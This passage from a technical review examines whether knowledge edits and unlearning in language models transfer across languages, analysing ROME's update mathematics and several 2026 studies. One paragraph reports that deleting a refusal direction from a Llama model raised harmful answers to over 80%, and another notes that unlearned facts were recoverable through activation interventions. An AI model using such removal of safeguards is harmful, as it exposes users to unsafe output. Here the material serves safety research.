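The informative cases are those in which the model answers well beforehand, because the question is in the language of teaching. The table shows how unlearning in each language changed those scores:

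| Facts taught and tested in | Score before | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in English removed more than half of the model's score on facts taught in Turkish. This is odd because the model had scored only 11 when asked about those facts in English.

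Xiang and colleagues resolve this by showing that the model could retrieve more facts than its answers suggested. When they asked in English about facts taught in Turkish, telling the model to reply in Turkish raised its score by 33 points. When they asked in German about facts taught in English, requesting an English reply raised the score by 61 points. The German question must usually have retrieved the fact taught in English, but the model then failed to give the answer in German. In ROME's terms, this resembles shared keys with separate values. Language pairs that gained more from this instruction also tended to show more transfer of unlearning (r = 0.50).

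Some knowledge edits may behave in the same way. The multilingual benchmarks tested for the new answer in the language of the question, so they would miss an English edit if a Hindi question triggered it but the model could express it only in English. This can't explain every failure to transfer, though. For facts taught in Chinese, asking in English and requesting a Chinese reply raised the score only from 8 to 19, far below the 82 that the model achieved when asked in Chinese.

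The spelling of the authors' names may explain part of the pattern more simply. English, German and Turkish all use the Latin alphabet and can keep the same spelling, while Russian and Chinese translations would normally respell a name. English unlearning had large effects on facts taught in Turkish and German, a small effect on those taught in Russian and none on those taught in Chinese. The model may have learned to say "I don't know" when it sees a particular name, much as ROME's edits attach to the name of the subject. But names can't explain the whole pattern, because Turkish and German can also share spellings, and Turkish unlearning lowered the score on facts taught in German by only 8 points.

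The unlearning that transferred also mostly suppressed knowledge rather than deleting it. Internal states in the early and middle layers barely changed after unlearning, and most of the difference appeared in the later layers, which prepare the reply. Xiang and colleagues recovered about half of the removed knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B by intervening on the internal states, without retraining. They tuned the strength of the intervention on the removed facts themselves, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical case.

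### Facts taught in every language

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, found that unlearning in one language mostly doesn't carry over to others. They taught Aya-Expanse 8B the TOFU facts, which are about invented authors, in ten languages. They then used three methods to remove the facts about two authors in one language at a time. One invented author is a Kuwaiti novelist who won the Prix Goncourt. After English unlearning, the model made up a different prize when asked in English, but it still gave the Prix Goncourt in French.

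The difference from Xiang and colleagues' Turkish result is probably due to how the facts were taught. The researchers taught Aya-Expanse each fact once in each of ten languages, so an English correction left nine versions they had taught directly, whereas a fact taught only in Turkish has no other versions like this. The ten-language design is probably more realistic for famous facts, which appear in many languages during pretraining. Private information about one person, which is what people most often want a model to forget, may well appear in only one language.

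There were some large exceptions. With one of the methods, unlearning in Russian reduced the probability of the true answers in English to a fifth of its earlier value, and unlearning in English reduced it in Russian to 38%. However, the probability of answers that the model was supposed to keep fell in a similar pattern across languages, so some of the apparent transfer was damage to the model. When the researchers made the model unlearn the novelist in French, it answered the French question by repeating a garbled version of his name, and its English answer was also garbled.

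In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested seven methods on TOFU in English, Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, removing facts about 20 authors at once. A method passes if a statistical test can't distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that never learned the facts (in TOFU, a p-value above 0.1). On three multilingual models, only UNLEARN, which Lizzo and Heck developed, passed in Spanish after the facts were removed in English.

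This is weaker evidence against transfer than it appears, because on the same three models UNLEARN was also the only method that passed within English. Most of the other methods had achieved nothing in English that could have transferred. FLAT's results are more informative. On Llama 3 it came close to passing in English, with a p-value of 0.084, but its p-value in Spanish was around 10⁻¹². The other two models showed the same pattern.

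UNLEARN searches the weights for directions that carry the facts and removes those that other tasks don't need. When Lizzo and Heck removed the directions common to all the languages, the model lost the facts in every one of them. When they removed only the directions specific to one language, the model lost the facts mainly in that language. This suggests that a taught fact has a shared part and a language-specific part. However, after unlearning in English, Llama 3's overall performance score in Hindi fell from 0.41 to 0.28.

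Both studies taught the facts in the languages they tested. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *μ²-Bench*, also tested languages used neither to teach the facts nor to remove them. They invented 250 people with 20 facts each and wrote the questions in 12 languages. In one setting, they taught Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B about 200 of these people in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, removed the facts about 1%, 3% or 5% of them in the same four languages, and also tested in Spanish, Latvian, Chinese and Urdu. In the other, they taught the facts in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai. A reference model that learned only the facts to be kept serves as the lower baseline.

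Hwang and colleagues compared four methods, adjusting each so that the model kept at least 90% of its original score on the remaining facts. This prevents a method from looking good simply because it damages everything. LingTea, the only one of the four designed for several languages, usually did best. Across 12 combinations of model, setting and amount removed, it left the fewest correct answers about the removed facts in 8 cases when models were tested in the teaching languages, and in 11 when they were tested in other languages. These counts rank the methods but don't measure how much knowledge the best one left behind. They also found that unlearning sometimes made models mix languages within a reply, which makes it harder to judge whether a model has forgotten a fact.

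### Whether damage spreads further than repair

A 2025 study by Lu and Koehn, cited by Farashah and colleagues, found that false information trained into a model in one language can spread to others, and that the usual unlearning in English does not remove it. If this is typical, a harmful change spreads between languages more easily than its correction. Xiang and colleagues found that newly taught facts spread much less, at least when the model had to answer in the language of the question.

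The RefusEU results are consistent with Lu and Koehn's. Deleting the refusal direction from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model increased harmful answers in every language, from 3% to 81% in English and from 7% to 73% in Slovenian. Refusal training in English then restored refusals almost completely in English but only partly in Slovenian. However, deleting a direction is a very different intervention from training on examples, and it may have been the more powerful one. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning the same model in one language, once to spoil its behaviour and once to repair it, with the same number of examples each time.

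### Stopping an output or recognising a request

These studies may disagree because some corrections only have to stop a kind of output, while others require the model to recognise a kind of request. Toxic words in different languages depend on some of the same neurons, so training a model in English to produce fewer of them can also reduce them in Korean. But to refuse a harmful request in Slovenian, the model must recognise that the request is harmful.

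Another experiment by Farashah and colleagues seems to support this. They gave Aya-Expanse multiple-choice questions based on national stereotypes, such as where a person described as "wealthy" comes from, and trained it in English to choose "Unknown". The model then chose stereotyped answers much less often in all ten languages, although removing facts from the same model had mostly affected one language. But it may have learned a general preference for "Unknown" rather than learning to avoid stereotypes. Without an extra penalty during training, it also started giving neutral answers to unrelated questions. A general preference would probably transfer easily because the questions have the same format in every language.

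Other results fit the explanation poorly. After training in English, the small Llama model recognised most harmful requests in all 12 languages. Xiang and colleagues also trained a model to stop producing an output when they taught Qwen2.5-7B to withhold facts, but training in English had no effect on facts taught in Chinese. Suppression seems to transfer only when the languages share whatever the training suppresses.

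The breadth of the correction may matter more. The experiments that corrected toxic or unsafe behaviour used thousands of varied examples, while Xiang and colleagues' unlearning covered 40 questions about two invented authors. Pretraining also exposes a model to insults and dangerous requests in many languages, but the model had learned about the invented authors in only one. A representation of toxicity shared across languages can therefore exist before the correction starts, whereas one of an invented author has to form during a short period of training.

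### Script, relatedness and the amount of text

Lizzo and Heck's study includes nearly the test that the editing benchmarks lacked, because they also wrote the Hindi and Chinese questions in Latin letters. The table shows p-values after English unlearning with UNLEARN, where anything above 0.1 counts as forgetting:

| Tested in | Llama 3 | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.248 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.263 |
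| Hindi, usual script | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.149 |
| Chinese, usual script | not tested | 0.046 |
| Chinese, Latin letters | not tested | 0.153 |

A p-value doesn't measure how much a model has forgotten, and the cut-off at 0.1 makes a moderate difference look like the difference between success and failure. Still, writing the question in Latin letters helped in every case, even though the language stayed the same. The whole question changed script, so the effect of the author's name can't be separated from that of the other words. The language also mattered, because unlearning in romanised Hindi had more effect on Hindi in its usual script than unlearning in English did.

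The amount of text that exists in each language may explain the failures in RefusEU. Script can't explain them, because all 12 languages use the Latin alphabet, and neither can distance from English. Czech and Slovak are so similar that their speakers can largely understand each other, but after English training the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to 3% of Czech requests and 14% of Slovak ones. The rate for Polish, another Slavic language, was 2%. The most obvious difference is that far more text exists in Polish and Czech than in Slovak or Slovenian. The Baltic languages fit this pattern too. English training left 16% of the original harmful answers in Lithuanian and 13% in Latvian, compared with 2% in Polish and 5% in Czech.

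Farashah and colleagues argue that the amount of text does not fully explain how unlearning transfers. Of the three measures of distance between languages they tested, difference in syntax best predicted the effects of unlearning. But the correlations were only between 0.35 and 0.40, so syntax accounts for at most about 16% of the variation. Script was not among the measures and may account for some of the rest.

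Unlearning in Chinese lowered scores on facts taught in English by only 7 points, less than unlearning in German or Turkish did. Chinese is therefore the clearest exception to the pattern Xiang and colleagues suggest, in which unlearning transfers most strongly from the languages with the most text in Qwen2.5-7B's pretraining. They count Chinese among those languages. The pattern does hold for English.

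Whether a correction transfers to another language may depend on script for some corrections and on the amount of training text for others. Every TOFU question depends on an author's name, so changing the script removes the string the model relies on most. A harmful request usually contains no such name, so whether the model refuses it in Slovak probably depends more on how well it understands Slovak, and therefore on how much Slovak text it was trained on.

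## What the mathematics of a weight edit shows about languages

Testing an English edit with translated questions shows whether it works in Hindi, but not why it fails. For ROME and related editors, the update formula lets us calculate how much the edit changes the edited layer's output for a Hindi question, and in what direction. Verma and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B in five languages. They found that the Hindi question barely triggers the English edit, and that the change it does trigger differs from the one a Hindi edit would make.

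### What a Hindi question receives

Suppose ROME has used an English prompt to edit a model so that it gives Paris as the Space Needle's location. Let k₁ be the key for the tower's English name and k₂ the key for its Hindi name.

1. Before the edit, the layer returns Wk₂ for the Hindi name.
2. After the edit, it returns Wk₂ + αr₁, where r₁ is the English residual. The factor α is the uᵀk of the ROME update, here k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁). At 1, the Hindi question receives the whole English change, and at 0 none of it.
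3. To find out what a Hindi edit would have done, the researchers run the editor on the Hindi prompt as well. This gives a Hindi residual, r₂.
4. The gap between the two is g = r₂ − αr₁.

Verma and colleagues then split r₂ into a part that lies along r₁ and a part perpendicular to it:

r₂ = γr₁ + r₂⊥, where γ = (r₂ · r₁) / ‖r₁‖²

Substituting this into the gap gives g = (γ − α)r₁ + r₂⊥. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras

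‖g‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

The first term disappears if α equals γ, but the second doesn't depend on α. An English edit can only push along r₁, so it can't supply any of r₂⊥, however well the keys match.

For ROME at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the reported averages for Hindi are α = 0.025, γ = 0.231 and ‖r₂⊥‖/‖r₁‖ = 0.901. As an illustration, the relative squared gap is then

0.206² + 0.901² ≈ 0.04 + 0.81 ≈ 0.85

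The last three columns below apply the formula to the reported averages. They compare the gap with no edit (α = 0), after the English edit, and with the best possible match between keys (α = γ). These values are only illustrative, because squaring an average is not the same as averaging the squares over many facts.

| Language | α | γ | ‖r₂⊥‖/‖r₁‖ | Squared gap, no edit | After English edit | Best possible α |
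|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.913 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.901 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.882 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.297 | 0.966 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The English edit closes almost none of the gap in Hindi, and more than nine-tenths of it would remain even if the keys matched perfectly.

### Why the Hindi name barely triggers the edit

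In Llama-3.1-8B, α peaks at about 0.4 near layer 12 for German but stays below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. Verma and colleagues relate this to grammar, noting that English and Chinese put the verb between subject and object, while Hindi and Urdu put it last. However, ROME's key depends only on the subject's name and the words before it, so a verb at the end of the prompt can't affect the key directly. German often keeps the English spelling of names, which may be a simpler reason for its higher α.

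α can also be low when the model represents the two names similarly. ROME includes C⁻¹ in its formula to protect existing facts, and this gives little weight to directions in which ordinary keys tend to be large. Two keys can therefore be almost identical and still have an α of zero. For example, suppose k₁ = (10, 1), k₂ = (10, −1), and C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The keys have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ = 100/100 − 1 = 0, so the edit has no effect on k₂. The English and Hindi keys might likewise be similar in directions that C⁻¹ gives little weight.

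Keys can also change within a single language. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that ROME's edits in higher layers still work on the edit prompt but much less well on reworded versions of it. It suggests that rewording moves the subject's key away from the one ROME used.

When MEMIT edits many facts at once, a Hindi question about one fact can also pick up residuals written for the others. Verma and colleagues measure this by dividing how strongly each question matches the other edits by how strongly it matches its own. In batches of 50, a ratio of 7 would mean that a question matches each of the other 49 edits about as strongly as its own. The ratio reached 8 to 20 for Hindi and Urdu, compared with 4 to 5 for German. A Hindi question therefore receives little from a batch of English edits, and most of that comes from edits about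 other subjects.

### Why the residuals might differ

Verma and colleagues think the perpendicular part of the residual is the main barrier, because it is large in every language and layer they examined. They tested several simpler explanations for it.

Layer 20 might be a bad choice for some facts. A check on 82 facts therefore used whichever of seven layers had the smallest perpendicular part, chosen separately for each fact and language. This lowered the average from between 0.86 and 0.93 at layer 20 to between 0.77 and 0.80. No practical editing method could choose layers this way, because it requires knowing the residual in the target language. Taking the lowest of seven measurements also favours values that are low by chance, so even this modest improvement is probably somewhat overstated. A poor choice of layer therefore can't account for most of the mismatch.

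Answer length also isn't the main reason the perpendicular part is large, though longer answers might need more complicated changes. Among 382 ZsRE facts with answers of 1 to 16 tokens, the perpendicular part was already between 0.83 and 0.89 for one-token answers. It was slightly larger for answers of five or more tokens, but the difference was significant only in Chinese (0.97 against 0.89). All of these answers are short, so the result may not hold for paragraphs.

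r₂ might also differ from r₁ but follow from it by some rule, which an editor could learn and use to convert English residuals into Hindi ones. Verma and colleagues tried to learn such a rule with a linear model, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour method. At layer 20, the best R² was 0.036 for German and 0.012 for Hindi, so the English residuals explained only 3.6% of the variation in the German residuals and 1.2% in the Hindi ones. They also prove that the unexplained variation sets a minimum error for any correction that uses the English residual alone. The proof doesn't cover corrections that also use the keys, the prompt or the identity of the target language.

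The low R² is hard to interpret. Going by the reported averages, r₁ and r₂ have a cosine similarity of about 0.46 in German. If this overlap were specific to each fact, multiplying the English residual by a constant would already explain about a fifth of the variation in German. Perhaps most of the overlap is common to all edits, such as a general push towards changing the answer. R² excludes anything that is the same for every fact. The three methods may also have missed part of the relationship, since they first compressed vectors of 4,096 numbers to 100 or fewer.

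### German has as large a gap as Hindi

The gap does not determine whether an edit transfers. English edits usually affect German answers substantially and Hindi answers very little, although the relative squared gap in the illustration is similar for the two languages, at 0.90 in German and 0.85 in Hindi.

Verma and colleagues checked the connection more directly by calculating a transfer penalty for each fact. The penalty is how much more a native edit raises the log-probability of the new answer than an English edit does. Across layers 12 to 24, the correlations between the gap and the penalty were statistically reliable but weak, ranging from 0.10 to 0.22 depending on the language and the type of correlation. Using Pearson correlation, the gap accounts for at most about 3% of the variation in the penalty.

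Later layers turn the vector at the edited layer into probabilities for the next word, so a gap between vectors at that layer matters only if it changes those probabilities. Verma and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, a small gap implies a small penalty. They do not claim that the penalty must be large when the gap is, because much of the gap may lie in directions that hardly affect the answer.

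The ratio ‖r₂⊥‖/‖r₁‖ also grows as r₂ gets longer in the same direction, so it doesn't measure the angle between the residuals r₁ and r₂. The tangent of that angle is the ratio divided by γ. The averages in the table give angles of about 63° for German, 73° for Chinese, 76° for Hindi and 77° for Urdu. A German edit therefore points closer to the English direction than a Hindi edit does, which the size of the perpendicular part alone doesn't show. Even 77° suggests some relation, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always lie within about 3° of a right angle.

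### Two English wordings, and two runs of one edit

We need to know how far apart two English residuals would be before attributing any of these angles to language. Verma and colleagues tested this with 21 facts that can be stated in reverse, as in "The capital of X is Y" and "Y is the capital of X". They compared the residual for the original English prompt with those for an English paraphrase, the reversed English statement and translations into the other four languages. The angles below are calculated from their averages.

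| Compared with the English original | γ | ‖r₂⊥‖/‖r₁‖ | Approximate angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.556 | 0.718 | 52° |
| German | 0.591 | 0.826 | 54° |
| English, reversed | 0.522 | 0.829 | 58° |
| Chinese | 0.400 | 1.031 | 69° |
| Hindi | 0.229 | 0.941 | 76° |
| Urdu | 0.190 | 0.920 | 78° |

Two English wordings of the same fact need residuals about 52° apart. The perpendicular part that Verma and colleagues measured for Hindi is 0.941, compared with 0.718 for the English paraphrase, so most of it would appear without any change of language. The angle for German is hardly different from the angle for another English wording.

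A further gap remains for the more distant languages. Averaged over Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, the perpendicular part was 0.246 larger than for the English paraphrase (95% confidence interval 0.177 to 0.322). The size of this gap is uncertain because the test used only 21 facts, all of a kind that can be reversed, but its existence is fairly well supported.

A stricter control would run the same English edit twice with different random settings and measure the angle between the two residuals. Verma and colleagues do not report this comparison. ROME's search adjusts the vector's 4,096 numbers mainly to raise one number, the probability of "Paris", so many different vectors should work about equally well. If two runs of the same edit ended up 45° apart, most of the 52° between English wordings would come from the search rather than the wording.

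Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a similar argument about activation steering. For small changes, adding a vector v to an internal state changes the output by roughly Jv, where J is a matrix that describes the rest of the network. If Jv₀ = 0 for another vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, although they can point in quite different directions. They computed steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in two ways. The cosine similarity between a trait's two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the text differed very little.

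The mathematical argument also applies to edits, but the experiment supports it less than it seems to. Two sentiment vectors that point in partly opposite directions could have similar effects just because both effects are small. Steering also adds the same vector to every prompt, whereas an edit has to produce a particular answer.

Researchers have studied repeated edits mostly by their success rates. *FisherEdit* (2026) describes three runs of AlphaEdit on CounterFact facts, each with a new order of edits and new random settings for the search. Success averaged 99.7% on the edit prompt (standard deviation 0.1 points) and 90.2% on rewordings (standard deviation 0.75 points). Behaviour was thus very stable between runs, but either nearly identical or quite different residuals could have produced these scores.

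The search settings may add to the differences between residuals. Verma and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.5, which Ye and colleagues found to produce vectors well outside the model's normal range. Verma and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the unpredictability in r₂ comes from the search itself and from how confident the model was before the edit. A model that gives the Seattle answer a much higher probability in English than in Hindi would need different changes in the two languages even if it stored the fact only once.

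### Training the keys to match

Verma and colleagues next tried to remove the first obstacle by making the keys more alike. They trained layers 16 to 25 on up to 2,000 ZsRE facts in parallel translations. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the English key for fact i and the translated key for fact j, the training minimised the average of

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)], with τ = 0.07

This pulls each English key towards the key for its own translation and away from the keys for other facts. They combined it with ordinary training on Wikipedia text to limit damage to the model, then made edits in English using facts from CounterFact. The table shows the results for ROME at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, with efficacy (in per cent) and margin shift measured as in the multilingual benchmarks.

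| Tested in | α, before → after | Efficacy, before → after | Margin shift, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | | 50.8 → 63.6 | 0.24 → 1.45 |
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 72.6 → 61.2 | 0.38 → 1.18 |
| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 49.6 → 50.2 | −0.02 → 0.00 |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 46.7 → 59.2 | −0.03 → 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 33.6 → 39.5 | −0.20 → −0.15 |

The training worked as far as the keys are concerned. A Hindi question now received 62% of the English residual instead of 2.5%. But the perpendicular part for Hindi rose slightly, from 0.901 to 0.952, and γ reached only 0.261. The same illustrative calculation as before now gives

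0.357² + 0.952² ≈ 0.13 + 0.91 ≈ 1.03

The gap is larger than its value of 0.85 before training. Because α is more than twice γ, the English edit now pushes the Hindi question too far along r₁, and it still supplies none of the perpendicular part.

Measured by efficacy, training seemed to help Urdu and Chinese, do nothing for Hindi and harm German, but measured by margin shift, it seemed to help German a great deal and the other three hardly at all. The margin shift is the better guide to transfer because it already accounts for the floor. Urdu efficacy rose by 12.5 points although the edit barely shifted the margin, so the training had probably changed which answers the model favoured before the edit.

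English edits also became much stronger after training, so the German shift should be compared with the English one. It was 81% as large, close to the German α of 0.86. The English residual therefore worked almost as well on German questions as on English ones, relative to how much of it they received. The German residual still had a perpendicular part of 0.861, so a large perpendicular part doesn't prevent transfer.

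In Hindi, by contrast, the question received 62% of the English residual, but the edit had no effect on average. This is better evidence of a language barrier in the values than the size of the gap is. The pattern also holds for edits at layers 16 and 24, where the German shift was 69% and 79% of the English one and the Hindi shift was at most 2%.

One explanation is that the English residual pushes the model towards particular strings. "Paris" is correct in both English and German, while the Hindi answer is पेरिस. An edit that promotes the letters "Paris" would pass the German test and fail the Hindi one, even if the model recognised the tower in both. This would fit Xiang and colleagues' unlearning experiment, in which the model often retrieved a fact taught in English when asked in German, but could state it only in English. Checking whether the trained model answers Hindi questions with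 "Paris" in Latin letters would test this explanation.

The experiment has other limits. ROME worked poorly on CounterFact in this setting even in English. On Gemma-3-4B, the training lowered ROME's efficacy in 14 of 15 combinations of language and layer. It also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 4 to 8 percentage points in each language. In Urdu, accuracy fell from 45% to 37%, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing. The training aligned keys but not values, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn to use more similar values across languages.

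### Perpendicular edits in Chinese and English

Hu and colleagues used MEMIT to edit Llama3-8B in Chinese, in English and in both languages together, with 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 facts at a time, and compared the resulting weight changes at layer 12. The Chinese and English changes had cosine similarities of only 0.027 to 0.042. The researchers conclude that current models store multilingual knowledge in separate subspaces, which would be evidence against a shared store of facts.

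The conclusion goes further than the measurement. A rank-one edit is a residual multiplied by a key term, and the cosine similarity of two such edits is the product of two separate similarities:

cos(r₁u₁ᵀ, r₂u₂ᵀ) = cos(r₁, r₂) × cos(u₁, u₂)

If either similarity is near zero, the product is too. For example, a cosine of 0.3 between residuals and 0.1 between key terms would give 0.03, which is within the range Hu and colleagues found. So we can't tell from the low figure whether the languages differ in how the model recognises a subject, in what it retrieves, or in both. Hu and colleagues also report no comparison with two English wordings of the same fact, so it isn't clear how much of the separation is due to language.

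Their other measures add little. Substituting one language's change for the other's gave an error just above 1.4, which is what two perpendicular changes of equal size would give (√2 ≈ 1.41). The angle between the main directions of the two changes was above 60° throughout and close to 80° for small batches. But this measure is evidently unreliable for small batches, because for a single fact it gave 63° between the joint edit and the sum of the two separate edits, even though the cosine similarity between the joint edit and that sum was above 0.976.

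The overlap between the most strongly changed neurons might even suggest some sharing. Hu and colleagues describe the two sets as largely separate because their Jaccard index (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) stayed below 0.32. But an index close to 0.32 would mean that nearly half of each set was shared. If each set contained the top 5% of neurons, as in their test of joint edits, chance alone would give an index of about 0.03. However, some neurons may change strongly in any edit, so the overlap is not firm evidence of shared facts either.

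Hu and colleagues also found that editing in both languages at once produced almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes. They treat this additivity as further evidence that the edits are independent. But the MEMIT formula makes it likely whatever the languages have in common. If R₁ and K₁ hold the English residuals and keys, and R₂ and K₂ the Chinese ones, the joint change is

ΔW = (R₁K₁ᵀ + R₂K₂ᵀ)(C + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₂K₂ᵀ)⁻¹

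The first bracket is already a sum. The second hardly depends on the new keys when C is large compared with them, and MEMIT multiplies C by a large constant to protect existing knowledge. Suppose a model had the strongest possible sharing between languages, using exactly the same key for a Chinese name and its English equivalent. For a single fact, the joint change would still point in the same direction as the sum of the separate changes and differ only in length. Additivity is therefore no evidence that the model keeps its Chinese and English facts separate.

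The choice of layer may also exaggerate the separation. Hu and colleagues chose layer 12 because Chinese and English differed more there than in layers 9 to 11. They acknowledge that examining one layer and one type of editor gives only a partial view.

### Where the editor writes and where the model stores the fact

All of these measurements concern where an editor changes the model, which is not necessarily where the model stores the original fact. Verma and colleagues make this point, citing Hase and colleagues' finding that the layer where a fact appears to be located is often not the best one to edit. An editor can override an answer in a late layer after the model has retrieved the old fact elsewhere.

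The layers edited in this study suggest that this may have happened. Verma and colleagues tried ROME at nine layers and kept the one where English edits worked best, which was layer 20 of 32 on Llama-3.1-8B and layer 32 of 34 on Gemma-3-4B. Gemma's layer is so close to the end that the model has to be preparing particular words there, and a change that produces an English word would naturally differ from one that produces a Hindi word. Separate residuals at that layer are weak evidence about whether earlier layers use a common representation of the tower or its location.

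Even r₁ is not a stored fact, because it depends on a vector that the editor found by trial. The model might have learned the same fact quite differently from ordinary text, perhaps across several layers or through attention, which ROME leaves unchanged.

Verma and colleagues studied ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on two fairly small models with short answers, and they state that their results do not rule out shared multilingual representations. They also cite work by Fierro and colleagues suggesting that models represent subjects and relations in forms that largely transfer between languages. If that is right, a model could retrieve much the same fact for a Hindi question as for an English one, even when an edit written for the English answer fails to change the Hindi one.

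## Activation experiments: is the meaning shared across languages?

Researchers can look for shared meaning more directly by reading a model's internal states as it processes a prompt, or by changing one of those states and seeing how the answer changes.

### Copying part of an English question into another language

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, did this with three multilingual models: XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5. XGLM and EuroLLM process text from left to right through a single stack of layers, like the models in the editing experiments. mT5 reads the whole prompt with one stack and writes the answer with another.

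Their main method, activation patching, copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Suppose one prompt asks in English for the capital of France, and another asks in Russian for the capital of Germany. The test has three steps:

1. Run the English prompt and save the model's state at the last token, at one layer.
2. Run the Russian prompt, but replace its last-token state at that layer with the saved one.
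3. Let the model finish and read the answer.

The answer shows what the English state contained by that layer. Fierro and colleagues also used Russian-style prompts with the same subject and a different relation. The possible answers in this example, and what each would mean, are:

| The Russian prompt asks for | Answer | What the copied English state contained |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Germany | Берлин | Nothing that changes the answer |
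| The capital of Germany | Berlin | The language of the answer, but not the answer |
| The capital of Germany | Париж | The answer, but not its language |
| The official language of France | Париж | The relation "capital of", but not the language |

In tests like the first three rows, Fierro and colleagues often got the equivalent of "Berlin" and seldom the equivalent of "Париж". The model therefore selects the language before it retrieves the answer. In tests like the last row, states from the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM often produced the equivalent of "Париж". In these two models, information about the relation reaches the last token first, then the language, then the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language arrive at about the same layers.

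The "Berlin" result bears most directly on the two hypotheses. The copied state acts as an instruction to give the capital in English, and it worked even though the prompt named the country only in Russian. The Russian name must have produced a state from which an English question can retrieve facts. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model represents subjects and relations largely independently of language, and that only the final retrieval of the answer is language-specific.

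They changed a state and observed a different answer, which is better evidence than a similarity between two vectors. But they replaced the state only at the last token, never at the subject. Two vectors for Germany can differ in many ways, and the model can still retrieve the capital from either one. That would reconcile the result with Verma and colleagues' finding that a Hindi name barely triggers an English edit. Retrieval may use a part that the two names' vectors share, while ROME's formula compares the whole keys and gives some directions far more weight than others.

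The tests also covered only facts that the model got right. EuroLLM answered 2,332 of the questions correctly in English and 1,680 in Russian, but only 308 in Korean and 42 in Japanese, so Fierro and colleagues left Japanese out for this model. The results therefore describe successful retrieval. They don't show whether EuroLLM fails in Japanese because it doesn't recognise the subject or because it can't put the answer into Japanese.

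Earlier work had suggested that languages share a space of meanings. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues asked whether Llama models work internally in English, and later papers cite them for the view that models trained mostly on English use it as a hidden intermediate language. Dumas and colleagues patched states in a translation task and concluded that models represent concepts independently of language. In 2025, Wu and colleagues proposed the "semantic hub hypothesis", which also concerns meanings shared between languages. Dumas and colleagues found that the model settles on the output language first, whereas Fierro and colleagues found that it settles on the relation first. The tasks may explain the difference, since choosing the output language is central to a translation prompt but secondary in a factual question.

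### The same answer from separate records

A model that knows a fact in both English and Hebrew might have stored it once or twice. Correct answers can't distinguish these cases, so Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, used knowledge edits as a probe. Their dataset, CLIKE, has about 35,000 facts in 13 languages. They measured two things for each pair of languages:

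- Consistency: of the facts that the model knows in language A, the share that it also knows in language B.
- Sharing: of the facts successfully changed to a false answer in language A, the share for which the false answer also appears in language B.

If the model stores a fact once for languages A and B, editing it in A should change the answer in B. If it stores the fact separately for each language, the old answer should remain in B. For each language, the experiment used 500 facts that the model already knew. The edits were made mainly with MEMIT, and only exact matches with the false answer they introduced were counted.

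Sharing was much rarer than consistency. BLOOM, the most multilingual of the models tested, had the highest averages for languages with different scripts, at 36% for consistency and 8.4% for sharing. Within groups of languages with the same script, Mistral-7B had the highest averages, at 54.7% and 37.6%. The two measures gave opposite results for languages in Cyrillic script, which were more consistent with Latin-script languages than with each other, although edits transferred better among the Cyrillic ones.

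Consistency can be high simply because the model knows many facts in one of the two languages. If it knows most facts in English, then it will know in English most of the facts it knows in Russian, even if it stores a separate record for each language. So Ifergan and colleagues are right that agreement between languages doesn't establish a shared record.

Their other inference, that failed transfer implies separate records, is weaker. An edit can fail to reach Hebrew because the editing method wrote it badly, and they acknowledge that there may be several ways to change an answer, which may transfer differently. They found a correlation of 0.87 between the results of different editing methods, so a quirk of one method is an unlikely explanation. But ROME and MEMIT use nearly the same formula, so both could have the same flaw.

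Successful transfer is also ambiguous. "Bonn" and "Bach" are spelled the same in English, French, Italian and Spanish, so an edit that ties one string to the other would pass the test in all four languages without any shared meaning. Llama-2 and Mistral, which Ifergan and colleagues class as monolingual English models, showed an unusual peak of edits that reached exactly four languages, mostly the four with Latin script. Shared spellings are the most likely cause, because these models had little training in French, Italian or Spanish.

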